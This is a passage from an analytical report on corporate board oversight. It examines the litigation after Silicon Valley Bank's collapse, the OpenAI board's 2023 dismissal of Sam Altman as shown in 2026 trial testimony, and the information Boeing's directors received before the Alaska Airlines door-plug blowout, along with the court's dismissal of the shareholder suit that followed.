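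By June 2022, when the directors had just received the letter, harder questions could no longer have stopped the bank from buying the bonds. In the first three quarters of 2021 alone, it had bought $32.7 billion of long-term, fixed-rate securities while in breach of its limits. But the directors could still have questioned the removal of the remaining hedges in July, or told executives to raise capital months before customers were ready to run. Neither step was certain to save the bank, because the hedges covered only part of its bonds and a share sale might have caused the same alarm in 2022 that it did in 2023.

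### The suits against officers and directors

In January 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which took over the failed bank, sued six former officers and 11 former directors. It accused them of "egregious mismanagement" of interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to Claims Journal's *FDIC Sues 17 Former Silicon Valley Bank Executives, Directors Over Collapse* (2025). The complaint covers the bonds, the removal of the hedges and the December dividend. It also alleges that the officers changed the assumptions in a risk model "without legitimate basis" to make the breaches seem to disappear, according to PYMNTS's *FDIC Suit Against Former SVB Execs Highlights Continued Scrutiny of Risk Models*. The FDIC is seeking to recover billions of dollars, so its complaint presents only its side of the case.

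On 23 October 2025 Judge Noël Wise ruled that the FDIC had alleged enough for the case to continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure* (2025). Wise, like Zurn in the Boeing case, did not decide whether the allegations were true. The suit was still pending at the end of August 2026, when PYMNTS's *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC* appeared.

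A separate case has already tested many of the same arguments. The trust that succeeded the bank's bankrupt parent company sued the FDIC to recover $1.71 billion of the parent's deposits. The FDIC replied that the parent owed it more than that for mismanaging the bank, and Freeman heard the case without a jury in the summer of 2026. The former officers said they exceeded the limits mainly because they doubted the accuracy of the economic value model and followed advice from outside firms, including the asset manager BlackRock. The trust's lawyers argued that the regulators were judging reasonable decisions with hindsight (Sanneh, 2026, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*). They blamed the losses on an "unprecedented" bank run (Law360, *FDIC Says Excessive Risk Dooms SVB's $1.7B Claim*).

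The bank had set its limits in advance to guard against a large, rapid rise in interest rates, which weakens the hindsight argument. Its former finance chief, Daniel Beck, acknowledged in court that it had taken sustained "excessive risks" by its own definition, according to Law360's *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*. The hindsight argument still deserves some sympathy, since few forecasters in 2021 expected rates to climb so far so fast.

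Judge Freeman ruled for the FDIC on 28 August 2026. Freeman called the officers' doubts about the model a pretext and found that the officers had repeatedly acted against their advisers' recommendations. Freeman also found that the finance, risk and compensation committees had known of the continuous breaches and had failed to challenge management effectively, which undercuts any claim that executives hid the interest-rate problem from the whole board. The directors had not been grossly negligent in approving the dividend, Freeman found, because it followed an earlier policy and stayed within the bank's capital limits. But the directors were not parties to this case, so the ruling does not settle their personal liability, and Legge notes that it was open to appeal.

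The legal standard may also favour the directors. In February 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order Granting FDIC's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that ordinary negligence was enough to make the officers' conduct wrongful under California law, but the business judgment rule protects directors. Under that rule, courts do not second-guess decisions made in good faith, though the California statute behind it requires a director to take the care of a prudent person, "including reasonable inquiry". If the FDIC's suit against the 11 directors reaches trial, their defence may depend on what they asked about the breached limits.

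## OpenAI, 2023: a board that depended on the chief executive it oversaw

Supervisors criticised Silicon Valley Bank's directors for challenging executives too little. The directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, went as far as dismissing their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later OpenAI agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

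Most of the detailed evidence about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now owns a competitor. He accused Altman and others of betraying the charity he had funded. Former directors and executives answered lawyers' questions under oath in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in the spring of 2026. Witnesses can be prosecuted for lying under oath, so their testimony is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts that circulated in 2023. But Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest, and they often put an allegation in their own words and asked the witness only to confirm it.

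### Six directors and one main source

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It later moved nearly all its staff into a for-profit business that was open to outside investors but still controlled by the nonprofit. When OpenAI announced the chief executive's dismissal, it described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The nonprofit's directors served a charitable mission, to ensure that highly capable AI benefits humanity, and did not answer to shareholders. They could dismiss the chief executive without consulting Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the business.

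The board had six members, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. Three ran the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. The three outsiders had half the votes, so they could block a decision but needed an insider's vote to pass one.

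Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman was the board's main source of information about the company. She testified that she was not surprised when he failed to tell directors something, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026). McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reported. In the published testimony, no director describes having their own staff or a regular safety report that bypassed the executives. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley in the building only about as often as the board met, and he had not spoken to her or Toner frequently in 2023.

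OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. The directors could have asked it to send them its decisions, but most of what they knew about its work seems to have come through Altman.

New directors might have made the board better informed. Before the dismissal, the board considered adding one of several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to a deadlock, according to deposition extracts in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). The deadlock left the board without a safety specialist from outside the company, though a chief executive may reasonably prefer directors with business experience.

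Toner also described an attempt to remove D'Angelo. In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora had a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The board had previously agreed that a director could not be closely involved with a company that trained rival models, but Quora did not train its own. Brockman also said that D'Angelo caused confusion inside OpenAI by being both a customer and a director. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active overseer. This is her interpretation, and a director who buys from the company and its rivals does have a conflict. But the episode helps explain why the outside directors later feared that Altman would act against them if he learned of their discussions.

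### The ChatGPT launch and the startup fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She testified at the trial that she had seen screenshots there. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider, reports that she first heard of the release because an employee asked another director whether the board knew. In both versions, she did not hear of it from Altman. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis has children with Musk, and his lawyers represented her, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

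Altman answered in general terms, telling the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. His silence about ChatGPT was plausibly innocent. OpenAI called it a research preview, few people expected its success, and the directors had already seen a demonstration of GPT-4, a more powerful model, that summer. If Altman thought the release was minor, the omission shows that nobody had told him which launches to report. He was left to decide for himself, as Boeing's management did when choosing which safety problems to bring to its board.

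The startup fund is harder to explain as a matter of routine. OpenAI had set up a fund that invested in young companies and gave some of them engineering help. Toner testified that D'Angelo heard questions about its structure from investors at a dinner and emailed the board and executives to find out more. From the replies, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. This troubled them partly because he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, which at OpenAI meant having no financial interest in the company. (By the usual definition no chief executive is independent.)

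Altman testified that he never received money from the fund, according to Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026). He said he held the position temporarily because he was the only senior executive without OpenAI shares, and anyone else's ownership would have had bad tax consequences. OpenAI has also called the arrangement temporary, and he gave up the fund in 2024. These answers address whether he profited but don't explain why the directors had to find out from a dinner conversation. His lack of shares was also why he counted as independent, so the board had a particular interest in knowing about anything that might qualify his independence.

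### What directors heard about safety reviews

Toner said on the podcast that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes several times, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. In her deposition, McCauley confirmed that three incidents involving the safety board had contributed to Altman's dismissal.

| Subject | What Altman allegedly said or left out | Who lacked the correct information | Published evidence |
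|---|---|---|---|
| Three additions to GPT-4 | He said the safety board had approved all three | The directors | McCauley's sworn confirmation |
| A test of GPT-4 in India | He did not say that it had gone ahead without the safety board's review | The directors | McCauley's sworn confirmation |
| GPT-4 Turbo, a later model | He said OpenAI's lawyers had decided it did not need the safety board's review | Mira Murati, the chief technology officer | Murati's sworn account; McCauley said directors saw screenshots |

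The first incident dates from winter 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by journalist Keach Hagey. McCauley did not say in her one-line answer how many of the additions had passed review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also lists the Indian test among the warning signs that led to the dismissal.

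The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is more detailed, but it concerns what Altman told a colleague. Murati testified that after Altman told her the lawyers had cleared the model, she asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) quotes her testimony that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". When asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. She made sure the safety board reviewed the model, to be safe.

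Murati's account contradicts the version that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked an expert witness to assume, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that none was required. The witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. If Murati is right, the review took place, and only the alleged false statement remains. A chief executive can misunderstand a lawyer, and Murati herself described a "misalignment" between the two men. Altman told the court that he disagreed with the witnesses who had accused him of lying to or misleading them, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

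Whether the reviews happened matters because directors had little other evidence that a model was safe. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe, and that the safety board's methods had become only "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A director without technical training could not have judged GPT-4's safety from its test results, but could have checked whether the reviewers had seen and approved the model, provided the answer came from the reviewers themselves.

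### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and others published a paper that presented the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival company, more favourably than OpenAI's. She has said that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. According to the extracts Heath published, McCauley confirmed that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave.

This is the best-supported claim that Altman said something false, because McCauley knew what she had and had not said. But she would have had to hear from someone else what Altman had said about her, and that person could have garbled it by accident. Altman did not admit to lying, but in March 2024 he apologised for a dispute with a former director that he could have handled "with more grace and care", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

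Sutskever also objected to the paper. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he told Altman that he supported removing Toner or asking her to leave. So Altman had a respectable case for asking her to go. The other directors objected to how he allegedly pursued her removal. According to Toner, they were already seriously discussing his dismissal at the time.

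### Fifty-two pages from two executives

Toner said the dismissal began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He told lawyers he had waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left for other reasons. He and Murati had also discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

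The outside directors then asked Sutskever for screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and sent it to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner in a disappearing email. He left Altman out because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman.

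The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows how little of this he had checked. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and so did several of the stories:

- He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has said that it did not fire Altman but asked him to choose between the two jobs.
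- He described the disagreement over GPT-4 Turbo without speaking to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through review, or whether Altman had opposed this.
- He described meetings between Murati and Altman at which another employee, Diane Yoon, had been present, and did not speak to her either.

When OpenAI's lawyer asked Ilya Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He had fully believed Murati. His memo suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had. By 2025 he thought second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

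Two senior executives therefore seemed to confirm each other, but much of the evidence came from one of them, so the board's two sources were not independent. However, the directors had more than the memo to go on, because Murati also spoke to them herself and they knew firsthand about the ChatGPT launch, the startup fund and the disputes over board seats. According to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026), Toner said that the two executives' concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

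Under oath, Murati partly supported the memo. She was concerned that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Asked whether she had found him candid and honest by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always", Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. But she called her criticism "completely management related". In September 2022, she had given Altman a written list of complaints about constant panic and changing priorities. The directors appear to have heard about her concerns only a year later, after Sutskever decided the board was ready to listen.

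### What secrecy cost the board

The directors feared that if Altman learned of their plans, he would organise against them before they could vote. His attempt to remove D'Angelo made this fear reasonable, but keeping their plans secret stopped them from testing their evidence. They could not ask Altman for his side, or question Kwon or Lightcap without risking that one of them would tell him.

On 16 November D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever told Altman of the decision by video at noon the next day. Altman testified that the directors said only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. When he warned that announcing the dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, they answered that it was too late to stop. OpenAI also declined to tell reporters what the lack of candour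 was about.

The directors had a weak public case partly because much of their evidence came from two executives who still worked at the company. To explain the decision properly, they would probably have had to reveal what Murati had told them or persuade her to tell the staff herself, which she did not do. Toner said that Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and that Murati did not realize her own support would do so. Murati says the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent.

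On 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, so he had apparently taken the job without seeing the directors' case.

### Four days

More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too. He later testified that he changed his mind because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". Altman and Brockman had already lost their seats, so the three outside directors still had three of the four remaining votes, but they had lost the support of Sutskever, who wrote the memo. Over the same weekend, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever opposed it and recalled Toner as its strongest supporter,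 but the talks soon ended over practical obstacles.

Altman made the old board's departure a condition of his return. McCauley, Sutskever and Toner gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman came back as chief executive but did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

The directors had an undisputed legal right to dismiss Altman, but it was of little use once the staff and the largest investor refused to accept his departure. Adams and Ferreira leave dismissal out of their model because directors may not know what information an executive has kept from them. OpenAI's directors believed they did know, but the threat of dismissal was still weak because the company could barely function without Altman.

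### What the WilmerHale review published

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarizing the findings, but not the full report.

WilmerHale found that the former directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They acted hastily, without warning important people, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.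 Taylor, who chaired the new board, told reporters that the old one had acted in good faith.

WilmerHale concluded that the directors' original announcement had accurately described their reasons, which confirms that they did doubt Altman's candour. The summary leaves open whether they were right to, which is the most important factual question, and it discusses none of the incidents that McCauley later confirmed under oath. The finding that his conduct did not require removal means that a board could lawfully have kept him, but it does not establish that he had told the directors the truth.

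McCauley also doubted Taylor's independence. She testified that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and she recalled, with some uncertainty, that Taylor had mentioned his many connections to Altman. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers. Robertson and colleagues reported that Zilis was more concerned that the public had never learned what the investigators found. Publishing the investigators' report would have answered some of these doubts, although companies have ordinary reasons to keep such reports private, such as promises to witnesses.

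At the same time, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, stronger rules on conflicts of interest, more board committees, and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Stronger conflict rules might have required Altman to disclose the startup fund. A hotline that led to directors rather than to Altman would at least have given Sutskever a more orderly way to raise his concerns than a disappearing email.

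### What the May 2026 verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

The verdict therefore settled only the question of timing. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, or whether Altman had lied to the directors or kept information from them. A verdict on the merits might not have settled whether Altman misled the directors either, because Musk's case was about the charity and the profits others made from it. His lawyers used the board's firing of Altman mainly to attack Altman's credibility. Neither Altman nor the former directors can cite the verdict as proof that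 they told the truth about 2023.

### A dishonest executive, an unprepared board or a loss of trust

The directors who dismissed Altman say that he withheld information and sometimes lied. Toner and McCauley both said so under oath, and Murati gave similar testimony about the lawyers' advice even though she had wanted him back. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats and Murati now runs a competing company, so all three have some reason to criticise him. Sutskever also started his own company, but he gains little by damaging OpenAI because he still has a financial interest in it that grows with its value. There is strong evidence that Altman left the directors uninformed about ChatGPT and the startup fund. The evidence that he lied to them is weaker, because it rests mostly on short answers to lawyers' questions, and he denies any intent to deceive.

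The directors' own conduct is easier to criticise. In the year between the ChatGPT launch and the dismissal, they could have asked for a list of planned releases, a register of executives' interests, and the safety board's decisions in writing. None of these requests needed technical knowledge or an accusation against anyone. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". In the directors' defence, the three outsiders had no majority and no safety specialist among them, and by Toner's account the chief executive stalled over adding one. Toner has also said that they were trying to improve the board's procedures before Sutskever came forward. The directors' mistakes do not make their allegations against the chief executive false.

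OpenAI says trust broke down for reasons unrelated to product safety, and Altman told the jury that he was fired over miscommunication, not lying. Toner partly agrees, having rejected the theory that a technical advance alarmed the board, and Murati's complaints were about management. But the directors said they lost trust because of particular statements, at least two of which concerned safety reviews. They had no way to examine a model themselves, so if they could not believe Altman when he said that reviewers had approved it, they could not know whether it was safe to release.

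## Boeing, 2019 to 2026: full safety reporting and another failure

Unlike OpenAI's directors, who had no regular safety reports to compare with what their chief executive told them, Boeing's directors were getting several kinds by 5 January 2024. That day, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. The crew landed safely in Portland, Oregon, and eight people had minor injuries.

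Three public pension funds sued Boeing's directors and officers, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026 in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The same judge had let the suit over the two MAX crashes go ahead in 2021. The 2026 ruling describes in detail what the directors heard, because the funds had again obtained the board's papers. Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, lawyers for two of the funds, use the same papers in their *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2025) to argue that the directors ignored what they heard. Zurn ruled on a later version of that complaint, and its factual claims have not been tested at trial.

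### The system Boeing built after the crashes

In August 2019, five months after the FAA grounded the MAX, Boeing's board set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee how the company designs and builds aircraft. A new safety organisation reported to both that committee and the chief engineer. In 2021 Boeing added a Chief Aerospace Safety Officer. The settlement of the first suit required Boeing to keep most of these arrangements until November 2025. It also required an independent chair and at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Another term was a five-year ombudsperson programme for employees with safety concerns, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation* by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm on the shareholders' side.

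Directors now discussed airplane safety at every board meeting, at least once every two months. The commercial airplane division presented its safety and quality risks each time, and the Chief Aerospace Safety Officer briefed the board twice a year. The Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, including three times in the week after the blowout. The committees also received regular written reports.

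| Report | Who received it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Aerospace Safety Committee | Safety and quality risks, with figures and planned fixes |
| In-service safety report | Aerospace Safety Committee | Recent incidents on Boeing aircraft and their causes |
| Implementation report | Aerospace Safety Committee | Progress of the safety management system, Boeing's company-wide procedure for finding and controlling hazards |
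| Special attention report | Aerospace Safety Committee | Other matters needing the committee's attention, such as repairs to faulty work |
| Compliance risk report, yearly | Audit committee | The main legal risks, including inaccurate factory records |

Boeing also adopted a procedure in May 2023 that required executives to tell the board or the safety committee about a serious event within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable. After the Lion Air crash, the first recorded message to directors had taken a week. But the rule covered only aircraft already in service, according to the law firm Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, and an executive decided whether an event met its "criteria and intent". No rule required anyone to tell directors about a dangerous fault in a factory. The lawyers compare this to telling the directors of Blue Bell, the ice cream company, about deaths but not about listeria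 in the plant.

In 2019, Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal where employees could report concerns. They filed about 2,000 reports over the period the complaint covers, but management chose which ones to show directors. The complaint alleges that directors saw only a few, all of which management described as resolved or unsubstantiated. It gives the example of Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at the 737 factory in Renton, who reported in October 2023 that his managers were losing and hiding faulty parts. His report allegedly went to the managers he was complaining about and never reached the board.

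### What directors heard before the blowout

The table shows some of what directors heard in 2022 and 2023. The Speak Up figures come from the complaint, and the rest follows Zurn's account.

| Subject | What directors heard | Management's response |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | After layoffs in the pandemic, many factory workers were new and inexperienced | More training |
| Supplier defects | Spirit AeroSystems, which made about 70% of each 737 MAX, was delivering flawed fuselages | A quality plan and repair stations; the board approved a $100 million investment in Spirit in October 2023 |
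| Rework (repairs to faulty work) | Up 2.4% since 2022, as of June 2023 | Training and simpler instructions |
| "Traveled work" (jobs done out of sequence, further down the line) | Supply problems were causing it on the 787 | Efforts to fix suppliers' delays and defects |
| "Stamping" (certifying that a job is done) | Violations stayed level from 2021 to 2023, and fixes had brought no meaningful improvement | Analysis of causes, mandatory training, better data |
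| FAA enforcement | The agency had sent letters of investigation and compliance notices | No response to particular letters is described |
| Speak Up | Boeing expected fewer reports in 2023 than in 2022 | Work on gaps in the process |

Executives did not hide the factory's troubles from this board. The 2023 compliance report stated that the work on stamping had not yet succeeded, which is more candid than anything Lehman's directors read about the bank's stress tests.

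The reports were less useful for judging whether the factory was getting safer. According to Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, executives tracked six measures of the factory's condition, including hours of rework and the number of jobs still unfinished when an airplane left the factory. They gave these to David Calhoun, the former lead director who had become chief executive, but not to the other directors until after the blowout. The rework figure that the safety committee saw in 2024 was well above the level management had marked as red.

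The fall in Speak Up reports was also hard to interpret, since fewer reports can mean fewer problems or less willingness to report them. Boeing stated in the portal's instructions that it could not guarantee confidentiality, and employees had to swipe an identity badge at a company computer to use the portal. In 2024, with regulators and Congress watching, reports rose by 500%. Some of that increase must have been a reaction to the accident, but it still suggests that the low figure for 2023 was not evidence that the factory had few problems.

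Management also gave the safety committee a favourable interpretation of at least one set of results. In 2022 a Harvard professor surveyed the Boeing employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 13.9% perceived interference from management and 24.1% feared retaliation if they reported a concern. Management told the committee that the survey was not directly comparable with earlier ones but still presented the results as an improvement, and the committee's chair repeated that to the full board.

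The directors' response is harder to determine. Minutes from before the blowout often record only that management answered questions, not what the questions were. They mention rework once and never mention traveled work. The funds had little other evidence, but vague minutes do not prove that the directors kept quiet.

### Four missing bolts

The panel that blew out was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where some versions of the airplane have an emergency exit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced what happened to it. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) gives this sequence:

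1. The fuselage arrived from Spirit with faulty rivets next to the plug.
2. Boeing workers opened the plug to reach the rivets. To do so they had to take out four bolts that stop it from sliding upward.
3. Nobody created a removal record, the document that Boeing required whenever workers disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted.
4. Workers closed the plug without the bolts. No inspector checked it, because there was no record to prompt an inspection.
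5. The plug crept upward by fractions of an inch on each of several flights until it came free.

Boeing's procedures allowed only certain technicians to do this job, and none of them was at work when someone closed the plug, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Nobody the investigators interviewed said they knew who had opened it.

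Investigators traced the missing record to Boeing's instruction for removing parts, which was unclear and hard to use. Staff had been failing to comply with it for at least ten years. Boeing had repeatedly made corrections that the FAA accepted, but they had not worked. The NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and criticised the FAA for failing to spot a recurring problem. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

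Several of the general warnings the board received were relevant to the accident. Workers opened the plug because of Spirit's defects, and the workers' inexperience made a mistake more likely. But the instruction for removing parts was the most specific cause, and the funds could not point to a board paper that named it. The closest evidence they had was compliance reports that mentioned FAA letters and notices without describing their subject. In a 2024 plea agreement with the Justice Department, which a federal judge later rejected, Boeing acknowledged that the FAA had taken numerous formal or informal actions over the company's removals policy since 2019. Some of the unspecified letters may therefore have concerned the process that failed, in which case the board received the warning without its subject.

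The directors' risk reports also depended on a safety management system that was still under development. The NTSB found that the system had not identified the risk of an error like this one. A committee could therefore have studied those reports closely without learning of that risk.

An expert panel, which Congress ordered after the crashes, had meanwhile been examining that system. It worked from March 2023 to February 2024, so most of its evidence predates the blowout. It conducted more than 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* describes a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff over safety culture. Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to report problems to their managers. The panel could not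 verify that anyone systematically recorded or resolved those reports. It also learned that managers might have to investigate reports from their own teams.

These findings help explain how directors could receive so much information and still miss what workers knew. If an employee mentioned a confusing instruction to a supervisor who did not log it, the concern would not appear in the Speak Up figures or the risk register. The panel relied mainly on interviews and did not investigate the blowout, so it cannot show that this happened with the removals process. Boeing told Skift (2024) that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up but there was "more work to do". In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing alone.

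### Why the court dismissed the claims

A claim that directors have harmed their company belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can take over the claim only if too many directors cannot make that decision impartially. The funds argued that most of Boeing's directors could not be impartial because they were likely to be found liable under the *Caremark* duty. Zurn therefore had to decide whether the alleged facts suggested that the directors had acted in bad faith, which *Caremark* liability requires.

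The funds argued that the directors had ignored what they learned through the board's new system for reporting on airplane safety. The funds could no longer claim, as the shareholders had in the first suit, that the board had no such system. They filled 95 pages with reports and presentations from three years of meetings, and claimed that nearly every update about manufacturing risk was a red flag.

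Zurn required much more of a red flag than that. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), by a law firm, summarises the test. A warning that reaches the directors must also make the need to act evident. They must consciously ignore it, and it must be closely connected to the harm that follows. The funds' examples failed for different reasons:

- **Inexperienced workers, supplier defects, rework and traveled work** were ordinary business risks for a manufacturer, which courts leave to directors' judgement.
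- **Missing removal records** never came clearly to the directors' attention, because the funds did not show that they knew what the FAA's letters were about.
- **Stamping violations** did come to their attention, but alongside an account of what management was doing about them, so the reports did not show that the board itself had to step in.
- **Debris left in aircraft, poor control of tools, unapproved parts and retaliation against certification staff** had no demonstrated link to the blowout.

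Zurn wrote that these were at most "yellow flags". The ruling is sound on the last group, since a board's neglect of one hazard does not cause an accident from another. Its treatment of removal records is harder to accept, because it means a board paper protects directors better if it omits the subject of a regulator's complaint.

Stamping was the funds' best example, because directors knew that staff were breaking the rules and that two years of effort had not helped. Zurn answered that trying and failing to fix a problem is very different from consciously deciding to disregard it. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, contrast this with a 2025 ruling about Regions Bank. In that case, another Delaware judge held that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none did alone, and that taking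 a year and a half to end a violation could suggest bad faith. But the judge saw signs that the bank's board had deliberately delayed to find a way to replace the income from an illegal practice. The funds had no comparable evidence about Boeing's directors.

The funds did argue that the board had put profit before safety by approving targets to raise MAX production from 16 airplanes a month in mid-2021 to nearly 60 by early 2025. Zurn replied that the targets broke no law and that management had postponed them when the factory fell behind. Management moved the goal of 38 a month, for instance, from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023. Boeing's finance chief, Brian West, conceded after the blowout that for years the company had prioritized moving airplanes through the factory over building them properly. His admission supports the funds' account of Boeing's priorities, but it does not show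 that the directors knew they were failing in their duty.

Zurn also objected to the funds' whole approach, because if regular risk reports could prove that directors were disloyal, a board would be safer remaining ignorant than asking for them. Zurn agreed with the directors' lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, three lawyers from the firm that defended Boeing and the directors, adds that reports of problems being fixed may show that oversight is working.

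The judge's concern about incentives is persuasive. Managers would write blander papers if every candid one might later appear in a complaint, and directors would have reason to want fewer of them. But Zurn had to decide only whether the directors were likely to be liable, not whether better reports would have kept the bolts in place. Directors can act in good faith on reports that are too vague to prevent an accident, and Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, stresses that the duty does not require them to be omniscient or infallible.

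### Which warning matters

The funds' argument is stronger as a criticism of the board than as a legal claim. Directors heard about untrained workers, faulty fuselages and unreliable records for two years, and they did not need to foresee a loose door plug to conclude that work in the factory was poorly controlled. Zurn's reply, that general risks are not red flags of a specific disaster, is a good reason not to hold them personally liable. It also describes a practical difficulty, because a director who hears that seven things are going somewhat wrong, and that management is working on all of them, has little idea which to question management about.

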